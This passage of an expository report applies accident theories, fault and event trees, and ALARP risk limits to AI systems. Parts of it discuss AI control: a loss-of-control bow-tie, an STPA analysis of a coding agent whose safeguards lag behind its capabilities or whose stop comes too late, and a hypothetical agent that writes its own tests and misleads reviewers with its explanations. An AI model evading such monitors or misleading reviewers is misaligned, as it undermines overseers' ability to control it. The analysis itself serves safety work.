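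Dulac and colleagues doubt that NASA could have followed this advice fully. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers that allowed flights despite unresolved problems. If NASA had waited to understand everything, it would never have launched the shuttle. By contrast, La Porte and a colleague wrote that high-reliability organisations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Air traffic controllers also keep aircraft well apart, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone a landing. These systems are loosely coupled, so their good record fits Perrow's theory quite well.

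Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI must together form a high-reliability organisation wherever errors could be catastrophic. If so, a program that drafts letters should be safer in a hospital where junior doctors question its output than in one where they just sign it. The advice is to report every anomaly and let front-line staff stop the system. But checking takes time, and hospitals buy such programs largely to save time.

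### Chernobyl and safety as control

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a safety test that had been delayed for many hours because nearby factories needed electricity. The night shift was poorly prepared, and the reactor was running at dangerously low power. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods moved down as designed to slow the reaction, but their graphite tips briefly sped it up, and the reactor exploded.

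Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use Chernobyl, where no broken part explains the explosion, to show that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. They go too far in saying that investigators found no departure from procedure, because the crew ran the test at about 200 megawatts when the plan called for at least 700.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory for such cases called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce a *safety constraint*, such as "inserting the control rods must always slow the reaction". *Controllers*, which can be people, programs, companies or regulators, are supposed to enforce these constraints. Each controller acts on its own picture of the process it controls, and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. At Chernobyl, the operators' picture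 was inaccurate because nobody had made sure they knew about the rods' effect, which the designers had known about for years.

In the hypothetical fuel depot accident, the safety constraint is that petrol must never flow into a full tank. An investigator looking for a broken part would stop at the stuck gauge, but one using STAMP would also ask why the program could keep filling the tank without a second reading, who gave it control of the valves, and how the regulator was supposed to find out. STPA, an analysis method based on STAMP, provides a procedure for asking these questions.

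STAMP predicts that an AI model can pass every test and still cause an accident once someone connects it to other systems. Under STAMP, the remedy is to enforce safety constraints at every level, from physical parts such as valves up to the regulator, and to remove the hazard where possible.

### More safeguards or fewer?

If the depot's operator wanted a second model to check the first, Reason's approach would support this provided the two models make different mistakes. Perrow's theory implies that the two could interact in unexpected ways, and that staff may relax because they trust the checker. Leveson favours adding controls, but only where they enforce a stated constraint.

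Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson. They think an added control helps when engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Controls added one at a time gradually stop matching the real system. Redesign can reduce both risk and complexity. For example, the operator could stop the program from controlling the valves, though someone would then have to work on Sunday night. Perrow and Leveson would probably both prefer this to adding a second AI model. The conflict is harder to avoid with an agent that is useful because it can act alone.

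### What AI researchers have borrowed

Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that AI developers haven't learned from past disasters. Organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, treat safe components as proof of a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. The hospital doctor who skims and signs the letters, for example, could take the blame for an error she had little time to catch.

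Studies of past disasters show that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, which is evidence against the idea that disasters are mostly freak events. That supports Leveson's theory more than Perrow's, but warnings are easy to find in hindsight. Many companies probably rush and ignore bad news without ever having a disaster, and these studies leave them out.

"Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a breach of safety standards comes to seem normal when nothing bad follows. *Challenger*'s engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies may similarly treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. Barkett and colleagues accept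 that their evidence, such as revised safety policies and departures of safety researchers, would also fit companies that are learning as they go.

The most common comparison is with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. They fall into four groups. Three cover early attempts to control the technology, international security, and treaties and institutions. Only the fourth, which is fairly new, covers safety regulation within a country. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software with countless uses, developed mainly by private companies and hard for inspectors to detect.

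Hatz replies that the comparison doesn't need close similarity to be useful. Researchers can take concepts from it, learn which approaches failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. They also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. This argument is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weak reason to copy nuclear rules. It also makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because both similarities and differences count in its favour.

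### Five differences that test the theories

AI developers have to discover much of a model's behaviour by testing it after training, whereas the engineers who designed Chernobyl's control rods could calculate what the rods would do. Perrow's theory fits AI best in this respect because it assumes that people won't fully understand the system. The high-reliability approach fits worst because it relies on nearly complete technical knowledge. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP's tools need changing for systems that learn from examples instead of following written rules.

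The best reply is that safety engineers have always worked with people, a component nobody designed. Engineers can't inspect an operator's brain, but they can limit the damage an operator's mistake will do. Treating a model like a human operator works well for deciding what it may control, but less well for predicting its mistakes, which can be very unlike a person's. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than amateur players. Amateurs still learned to beat it consistently by exploiting a hidden flaw.

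Reason's model is the least suited to deliberate attacks because, as Kroll and colleagues object, it treats failures as random. If three filters each miss one harmful request in 100, independently of one another, a random harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. An attacker who can test the filters separately needs only about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in all, if the tricks still work when combined. Perrow and the high-reliability researchers also focused mainly on accidents. STAMP is better suited to attacks because a safety constraint, such as keeping a valve shut, applies whether a gauge sticks or a hacker fakes its reading.

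Older industries also face sabotage. Under nuclear law, operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). The *Deep Ignorance* experiments also show that layers of safeguards can help against attackers. But AI has more potential attackers than a nuclear reactor does, because anyone with an internet connection can try to trick a chatbot and few people can get near a reactor.

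After an AI model is released, the company can update it or give it new tools, and customers can connect it to new equipment. High-reliability organisations are a poor guide to such a system, because the ones researchers studied changed slowly. Dulac and colleagues count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of aircraft carriers. Perrow's theory fits better, since every new connection can create new interactions. A STAMP analysis can include such changes, but only if someone keeps it up to date.

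Kroll and colleagues' strongest counterexample is large internet services, which change constantly yet rarely go down. This is partly because their engineers use an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, engineers have grounds to delay new features. The method works because outages are easy to measure and a few are tolerable, so it could not be applied to explosions at fuel depots.

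A fault in a widely used model can appear in thousands of places before any team using the model has learned from it. This is a serious problem for the high-reliability approach, which relies on skilled crews to catch faults in their own operations. It also undermines Reason's layers of defence if several of them use the same model, or different models with similar weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions shared failures, much as in an earlier experiment that Leveson ran with human programmers. Perrow's idea of tight coupling fits an update that reaches every copy of a model at once, and STAMP can treat the provider as a controller of all the copies.

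Older industries such as aviation have dealt with flaws shared by identical copies of a product. Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same flawed software, and after a second crash regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. Those crashes were about five months apart, whereas in July 2024 a faulty update to a security program stopped about 8.5 million computers within hours, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals.

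AI has little accident history, which limits most of these theories. Perrow's ratings are least helpful for a new industry if they depend partly on past accidents. Analysts can't use Reason's model to judge how safe a set of layers is without evidence of how often the layers fail together. High-reliability crews learn from near misses by comparing them with long experience of normal operations, which AI companies lack. STAMP is best suited to this situation because an analyst can look for missing constraints without estimating probabilities, but it doesn't show which missing constraints matter most.

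One defence of applying these theories to AI is that developers can learn from other industries' accidents, since poor communication and deadline pressure cause trouble with any technology. That is a good reason to fix those problems now, but how often they would lead to disaster in AI remains an open question. Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that can be used before a disaster happens. Companies are probably learning if they revise their safety policies mainly after new safety findings, but their standards are probably slipping if the revisions mostly follow competitors' moves.

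## Building accident scenarios and putting numbers on them

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code have to work out in advance how their models could cause serious harm, much as the operator of a large chemical site describes possible accidents in its safety report. The company first lists risks that might be systemic, taking account of past incidents, near misses and anything relevant from the AI Office. It then examines their nature and sources and decides which are systemic (Measure 2.1). The list always includes the four specified risks. For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios in whatever number and detail is "appropriate" (Measure 2.2), uses them to model the risk (Measure 3.3), and estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).

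Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why scenarios and estimates should be used together. A company that can take only one of two precautions needs estimates as well as scenarios to choose between them. Without scenarios to guide them, estimates tend to cover whatever is easy to measure, which may not be what causes the harm.

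The Code accepts estimates expressed as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or percentages and sums in euros. The methods must be at least "state of the art", but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew partly on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Two companies could therefore assess the same risk, one with a word and the other with a probability distribution, and both could reasonably say that they had complied.

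They could also reach opposite answers by defining the event differently, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Suppose a model has one chance in 100 billion of causing serious harm in any conversation, and holds a billion conversations a day. The harm is extremely improbable in each conversation, but over a year there would be 3.65 such harms on average. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 97%.

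### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Most of the methods come from nuclear power, aerospace and the chemical industry. Jackson and colleagues trace them to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex system.

An analyst builds a *fault tree* by starting from the accident and working back to its causes. At the fuel depot, the accident is an overflowing tank. For this to happen, the program must keep filling a full tank *and* the separate switch near the top must fail to close the valve. The program keeps filling if the gauge sticks *or* if the program misreads a correct gauge. When failures are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities wherever the tree has an "and". Where it has an "or", the rule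 is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose the gauge sticks once in 100 fillings, the program misreads it once in 500, and the switch fails once in 100. The program then keeps filling a full tank about 12 times in 1,000, and the tank overflows about 1.2 times in 10,000 fillings.

The tree also helps the analyst find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. A failed switch forms one such set with a stuck gauge and another with a misread gauge. The technician's mistake from the earlier example is a cut set by itself, because it leaves both devices wrongly adjusted. It happens once in 1,000 fillings and would account for nearly nine-tenths of all overflows, so the operator should deal with it before buying a better gauge.

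An *event tree* starts with a trigger, such as the tank overflowing, and traces what could happen next. The tree first splits in two on whether the wall around the tank holds the petrol. If it doesn't, the tree splits again on whether the vapour reaches a spark or drifts away, and if the vapour ignites, on whether the neighbours have left their houses or are still asleep. Every path ends in an outcome, and the outcomes range from a spill that needs cleaning up to a fire that kills sixty people.

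A *bow-tie* joins the two trees at the overflow. The causes are on the left, with the barriers that could stop each one, and the consequences are on the right, with the barriers that could limit the harm. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for AI in which the central event is people losing effective control of a powerful agent. Its barriers include tests for abnormal behaviour and limits on computing power on the left, and plans for an internationally coordinated shutdown on the right. Drawing the diagram is useful even without numbers, because it can show that a barrier everyone relies on has been planned but not put in place.

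All three diagrams must start from a definite event. That works for an overflowing tank, but not for the slow decline in the hospital letters, which has no trigger or moment of failure. The diagrams also lead analysts to look for parts that fail, and so to overlook accidents in which every part works as designed.

### Safeguards that lag behind the model

STPA, the analysis method based on Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control, is meant for such cases. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The next step is a map of who or what controls the system, what actions each controller can take, and what feedback it gets. The analyst then goes through every action and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

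- the controller doesn't take the action when it should;
- the controller takes it when it shouldn't;
- the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analyst works out why each of these could happen.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system may be both a controller, such as a program that operates valves, and something that people control. The same system can therefore appear twice on a map of the control structure. The paper's analysis covers only a simple control loop and leaves out groups of agents and systems that modify themselves.

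Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The company is a composite based on public documents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers identified eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works.

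They turned this hazard into three constraints. The safeguards must match the model's real capabilities at all times. If the model's capabilities outgrow the safeguards, the company must notice, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work the existing ones cover. If harm has occurred, the company must stop the model, check everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, repair the damage, and keep the model switched off until someone has shown that the safeguards are adequate.

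The map has three controllers. A software engineer gives the agent instructions and can change its permissions. A safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent itself writes code and runs commands that change the company's software. One unsafe action on the resulting list is the safety team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful.

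A fault tree could include "stop command fails", but the command could also work and come too late, without anything breaking. The team may recognise the danger at once but need approval from a manager who is in a meeting. The warning may be waiting in a queue, or other automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code. In the composite company, a person sees a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that ran one command every ten seconds could have run 180 more in that time.

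Carlucci and colleagues also used a method called FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. Their analysis suggested two ways the safeguards could fall behind. A company might upgrade its agent overnight but leave the monitoring system on settings that suited the old model. The safeguards could also fall behind gradually, as staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours.

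The second constraint requires someone with the authority to restrict the model. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found an executive who could approve use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but nobody named as responsible for pausing or restricting it. Such a person may well exist. An outsider can't check, but a regulator could ask the company who has that responsibility.

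Carlucci and colleagues accept that the results depend heavily on the analysts' judgement. Another team could draw a different map and find different hazards. Carlucci's team also used a language model to generate about 250 detailed scenarios, which they checked, and a second copy of the model to group them, so some kinds of failure may be missing. They gave no probabilities and didn't rank the hazards, because estimates from public documents alone would create a "false impression of quantitative grounding". A company that could fix only two of the eight hazards would need its own records to decide which.

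### A dangerous change to electricity-control software

An event tree can help with that kind of decision if someone can fill in the numbers. The numbers in this example are invented. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that controls its substations. Twice a year, on average, the agent writes a change that could cause a large power cut. Automated tests miss 1 in 20 of these changes, and human reviewers miss 1 in 10 of those that reach them. The company then installs each change in a few substations first (a *staged rollout*), which fails to reveal the problem 1 time in 10.

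If the three barriers fail independently, the expected number of accidents a year is:

2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is one accident in 1,000 years on average. Now suppose that the tests and the reviewers share a blind spot. Perhaps the agent wrote the tests as well as the code, and its explanation of the change persuades the reviewers to look for the wrong problems. In 5% of cases the blind spot defeats both barriers together, and in the other 95% they fail independently, as before. The chance that a dangerous change gets past both is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 5.5%, compared with 0.5% before. The accident rate becomes:

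2 × 0.05475 × 0.1 ≈ 0.011

This is about one accident every 91 years, eleven times the earlier rate. The table shows what happens to the two dangerous changes in an average year.

| What happens to the change | Independent failures | Shared blind spot in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch it | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers catch it | 0.09 | 0.086 |
| Staged rollout catches it | 0.009 | 0.099 |
| Accident | 0.001 | 0.011 |

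The company would hardly notice the difference in the first two rows. The third row is a better warning of the blind spot, because staged rollout would catch a dangerous change about once in ten years with it and once in 111 years without it. An engineer who finds such a change in one substation should therefore ask why both earlier barriers missed it, even though no customer lost power.

The blind spot also makes the tests somewhat worse overall, but that explains little of the increase. If the tests still missed exactly 1 change in 20, and the reviewers missed all of those too, the rate would be 0.01 a year. The rate therefore can't be calculated just from how often each barrier fails on its own. With the same three failure rates, it could be anywhere from zero, if the barriers never miss the same change, to 0.1 a year, if they overlap as much as possible, which is a hundred times the result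 for independent failures.

Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models for AI assume that their uncertain quantities are independent of one another, and that this assumption is rarely justified. One reason is that checking it takes a lot of work. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, while a model with ten has 45. *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it, allow an analyst to include such links. But standard versions can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers changing their methods after each failure, and the analyst can include only the links they know about.

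### Where the numbers come from

In a mature industry, the company could look up how often similar tests and reviews had failed. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk modelling for the most advanced AI is still at an early stage, and historical data are often sparse or missing. Incident records seldom help much. For instance, Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Analysts therefore combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

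*Benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks, are the easiest to obtain. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, grouped 19 benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace, with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish the job. Scores, where higher means safer, fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst answer to each item instead of the average.

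Part of that fall is automatic, because the lowest of several scores can't be above their average, even if the answers vary only by chance. The lowest score is more relevant for cyberattacks, because someone who wants help with one can keep rewording a request until a version works. The average is a better guide for the hospital letters, where nobody is trying to provoke an error. Neither figure is a probability of harm (a score of 70 doesn't mean a 30% chance), because both leave out how many people would try to misuse the model, what else they would need, and who might stop them.

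A *human-uplift study* comes closer to measuring a model's effect. Researchers give the same task to two groups of people, one with access to the model and one without, and compare how many succeed. Suppose 6 of 30 people succeed without the model and 12 of 30 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points lower with the model to 43 points higher. Even a precise result would apply only to the task in the study, and researchers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to build a real weapon.

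For biological attacks, some published estimates start from hypothetical experimental results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Righetti and Halstead that estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled 10 percentage points more science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. Such estimates can show a company which experiment would be worth running, but they can't replace its result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the evidence on biology is still too thin to support a numerical threshold.

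These studies are also becoming harder to interpret, because they need a comparison with people who don't use AI. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable records of attacks carried out without AI to disappear as it becomes part of ordinary work. Experiments with recruited volunteers may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

*Probabilistic risk assessment*, the nuclear industry's name for combining scenarios with probabilities, gives analysts a way to bring such evidence together. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted it with a systematic search for hazards, methods for tracing their effects forwards and backwards, and rules for recording uncertainty. The search covers hazards that arise because a model is very capable as well as those that arise because it makes mistakes. Touzet and colleagues give the formula it suggests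 for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented figures of 50%, 10% and 2% gives 0.1%. The formula doesn't assume independence, because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events. The formula fits an attack better than the accident at the depot, where nobody misused anything. To apply it to that accident, an analyst would have to replace "misuse" with something like "someone relies on the model for a dangerous task".

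Wisakanto and colleagues then place the result in a broad band rather than report an exact figure. They use six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine of likelihood. Bands are sensible when nobody can tell 0.1% from 0.2%, but they can hide a real improvement, because a company that halved a risk might still be in the same band.

### Nine models of cybercrime

The most detailed published numbers concern cyberattacks, where there are at least some records of crimes from before AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks ranging from fraudulent emails by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model calculates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the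 damage per successful attempt.

One model covers gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They lock a company's files, steal copies, and demand money to unlock the files and keep the copies private. To estimate the number of gangs without AI, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent the necessary software. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 40% of those gangs attacked companies with 75 to 250 employees, that 40% of those both locked and stole files, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw, which left about ten gangs.

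More cautious assumptions gave one gang and bolder ones gave 40. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the sources disagreed about how many gangs both lock and steal files. They estimated 200 attempts per gang each year, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the best guesses, 10 gangs and 200 attempts each, gives 2,000 attempts a year. The low ends give 75 and the high ends give 20,000. This range doesn't yet include uncertainty about the chance of success or the damage.

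The two quantities are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so Murray and colleagues used *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity from its range, with likelier values coming up more often, and multiplies them. The results show how likely each level of damage is. This also avoids the error of multiplying best guesses, which can differ from averages. If the number of gangs had a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the average under the formula they used would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5, because the range extends further above 10 than below it.

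Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part in estimating the effect of AI. They saw benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how each quantity in the risk model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve them. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. This one risk model required 50 such estimates from each expert. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

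The other eight risk models used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate estimates from five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the risk model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

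AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. It lowered the estimate in the other two, which covered espionage and attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected the tools to hinder skilled attackers. However, the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Some of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the method.

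Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated for this field, since they describe models from October 2025. The higher estimates, for an AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks, may be closer to the situation at the end of 2026. The range between experts is still informative, because it shows that they disagreed far more about how many attacks AI would bring than about how often an attack would succeed. A better count of attackers would therefore improve the estimate more than another test of the model's hacking skills.

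### Can anyone know these probabilities?

Leveson has long objected that nobody can know such probabilities in advance for software and human decisions, which don't wear out at a steady rate as a valve does. Touzet and colleagues also cite her point that analysts can't establish a system's safety by adding up the failure rates of its parts. In the coding agent's case, the tests, reviewers and staged rollout each had a known failure rate, but the combined estimate could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

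The objection is strongest for loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no established way to divide such an event into steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no reliable test of how inclined a model is to resist control. A precise figure would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever produced it. Touzet and colleagues, who favour using numbers, also warn that people tend to give exact-looking figures too much weight.

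The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody writes it down. Suppose the coding agent saves the electricity company €2 million a year, and an accident would cost €500 million. Considering money alone, using the agent makes sense only if the company expects fewer than 0.004 accidents a year, or one in 250 years. A manager who approves the agent without an estimate is acting as if the rate were below that threshold. The rate is 0.001 if the barriers are independent, which is below the threshold, but 0.011 with the shared blind spot, which is well above it. The manager doesn't need the exact rate to see that the decision depends on whether the tests and the reviewers miss the same mistakes.

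This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, but it doesn't answer Leveson. The figure of 0.004 shows what the manager would have to believe, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Some decisions also depend much less on the rate. If the company fitted a device that physically prevented the software from switching off more than a few substations at once, a large power cut would become much less likely, however often the agent made a mistake.

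Another reason to publish numbers, according to Murray and colleagues, is that others can show them to be wrong. If a company predicts that AI will increase the damage from some crime tenfold, and the damage doesn't change, the company learns that its method may be flawed. It would learn much less from predicting a "significant" increase. This check works only where harm is frequent and someone counts it. Jackson and colleagues found that even estimates of past damage vary widely between sources.

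Waiting to see whether a rare accident happens is an almost useless way to check an estimate of its rate, as it was for the hospitals that shared one model. If the electricity company thinks the two rates, 0.001 and 0.011 per year, are equally likely, ten years without an accident should raise its confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to about 52%.

The company could learn more in a week by planting dangerous changes in a copy of its system. Out of 200 planted changes, the tests and the reviewers would together miss about one if they failed independently, and about eleven if they shared the blind spot. This works only if the reviewers don't know which changes are planted and the changes resemble the agent's real mistakes. An engineer who invents the changes may leave out the kind of mistake that nobody at the company would recognise.

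## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and showing that it is met

The electricity company in the coding-agent example expected 0.001 large power cuts a year, or 0.011 if its tests and reviewers missed the same kinds of error. It could weigh those rates against the money it stood to lose. If people could die, it would also need a limit on how much risk it may impose on them. Regulators of dangerous industries have published such limits for decades, whereas providers of general-purpose models mostly set their own.

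### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This rule goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

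HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Inspectors settle most cases in between by checking whether a company follows established good practice. If a new technology has no such practice, the company has to compare the risk directly with the cost of reducing it.

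HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds an upper and a lower limit, which for a member of the public are a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of death a year. A risk above the upper limit is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits, and one below the lower limit is "broadly acceptable". A risk between the two may be tolerated only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

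These limits cap the risk to each person, but they can still allow accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose 5,000 people live near a chemical plant, and once in 10,000 years an explosion would kill 500 of them. Each neighbour's risk of death is 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the upper limit. Regulators therefore also draw a *frequency-against-deaths curve*, or F-N curve, which shows how often accidents at a site would kill N or more people.

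HSE fixed one point for such curves by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for chemical sites, extends this point to a line by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as deaths rise. The limit for 500 deaths would then be 1 in 50,000 a year, so the explosion at the plant would be five times too frequent.

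If each large power cut in the coding-agent example kills 50 people, the limit is 1/5,000, or 0.0002 a year. The company's optimistic estimate of 0.001 a year is five times that limit. If the blind spot exists, the rate is 0.011, which is 55 times the limit. To meet the limit, the company would need another independent barrier that misses no more than one in five of the remaining dangerous changes, or one in 55 if the blind spot exists.

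ALARP can require further safety measures even after the company reaches the line. Suppose the company gets the rate down to 0.0001, and a device that stops the software from switching off many substations at once would cut it to 0.00001. Over 20 years the device would save 50 × 0.00009 × 20 = 0.09 lives on average. HSE's guidance put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £150,000, counting deaths alone. If the device costs £1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the guidance mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they become grossly disproportionate, and on that basis the company would have to buy the device.

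The 50-death limit reflects a political decision. HSE derived it from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums. The ministers' decision concerned industrial sites, so it does not support applying the limit to software. HSE also treats the limit with some flexibility. It later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the limit, and its withdrawn guidance says it did not force companies to reduce a risk on these grounds alone.

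### One in a billion of what?

Other regulators' targets differ in both units and size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

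An aircraft type that flies ten million hours a year would meet the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours if it had one such failure a century. If an AI provider applied the same number per conversation instead of per hour, a model that holds a billion conversations a day could cause one catastrophe a day and still meet the target.

HSE's limit has a similar problem because it covers a single site or activity. If 100 electricity companies used the same coding agent and each just met the limit, an accident that killed 50 people would happen about every 50 years. A regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies to each company or to the model. Applying it to the model seems more sensible for a provider, whose decisions affect all 100 companies at once.

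Copying a risk limit from an older industry also requires choosing which industry to copy, and the limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treated a frequency above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, while a Swiss authority set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

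### Risk tiers and safety margins

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's text of the Code, a company normally defines its own *risk tiers* for each systemic risk it has identified. The Code contains no limit on deaths or damage. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, though they may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the company's current model has not reached. The company must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps them acceptable.

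Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take steps such as holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

A tier can be defined in specific terms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary company. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

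The company must also leave a *safety margin* for what its assessment might have missed. Suppose a model can handle five-hour challenges in tests. Better tools might raise that by half after release, to seven and a half hours, and the model's true ability might be a fifth higher than the tests showed, which would bring the figure to nine. The company should then treat the model as having reached the eight-hour tier. The Code also requires the margin to allow for safeguards that fail, but it lets the company decide how large the margin should be.

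Real companies' tiers can be much less exact. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a "High" tier for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" tier for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Deciding which tier a model has reached takes judgement as well as testing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. This is close to how a safety margin should work, because OpenAI responded without waiting for proof that Astra had those capabilities.

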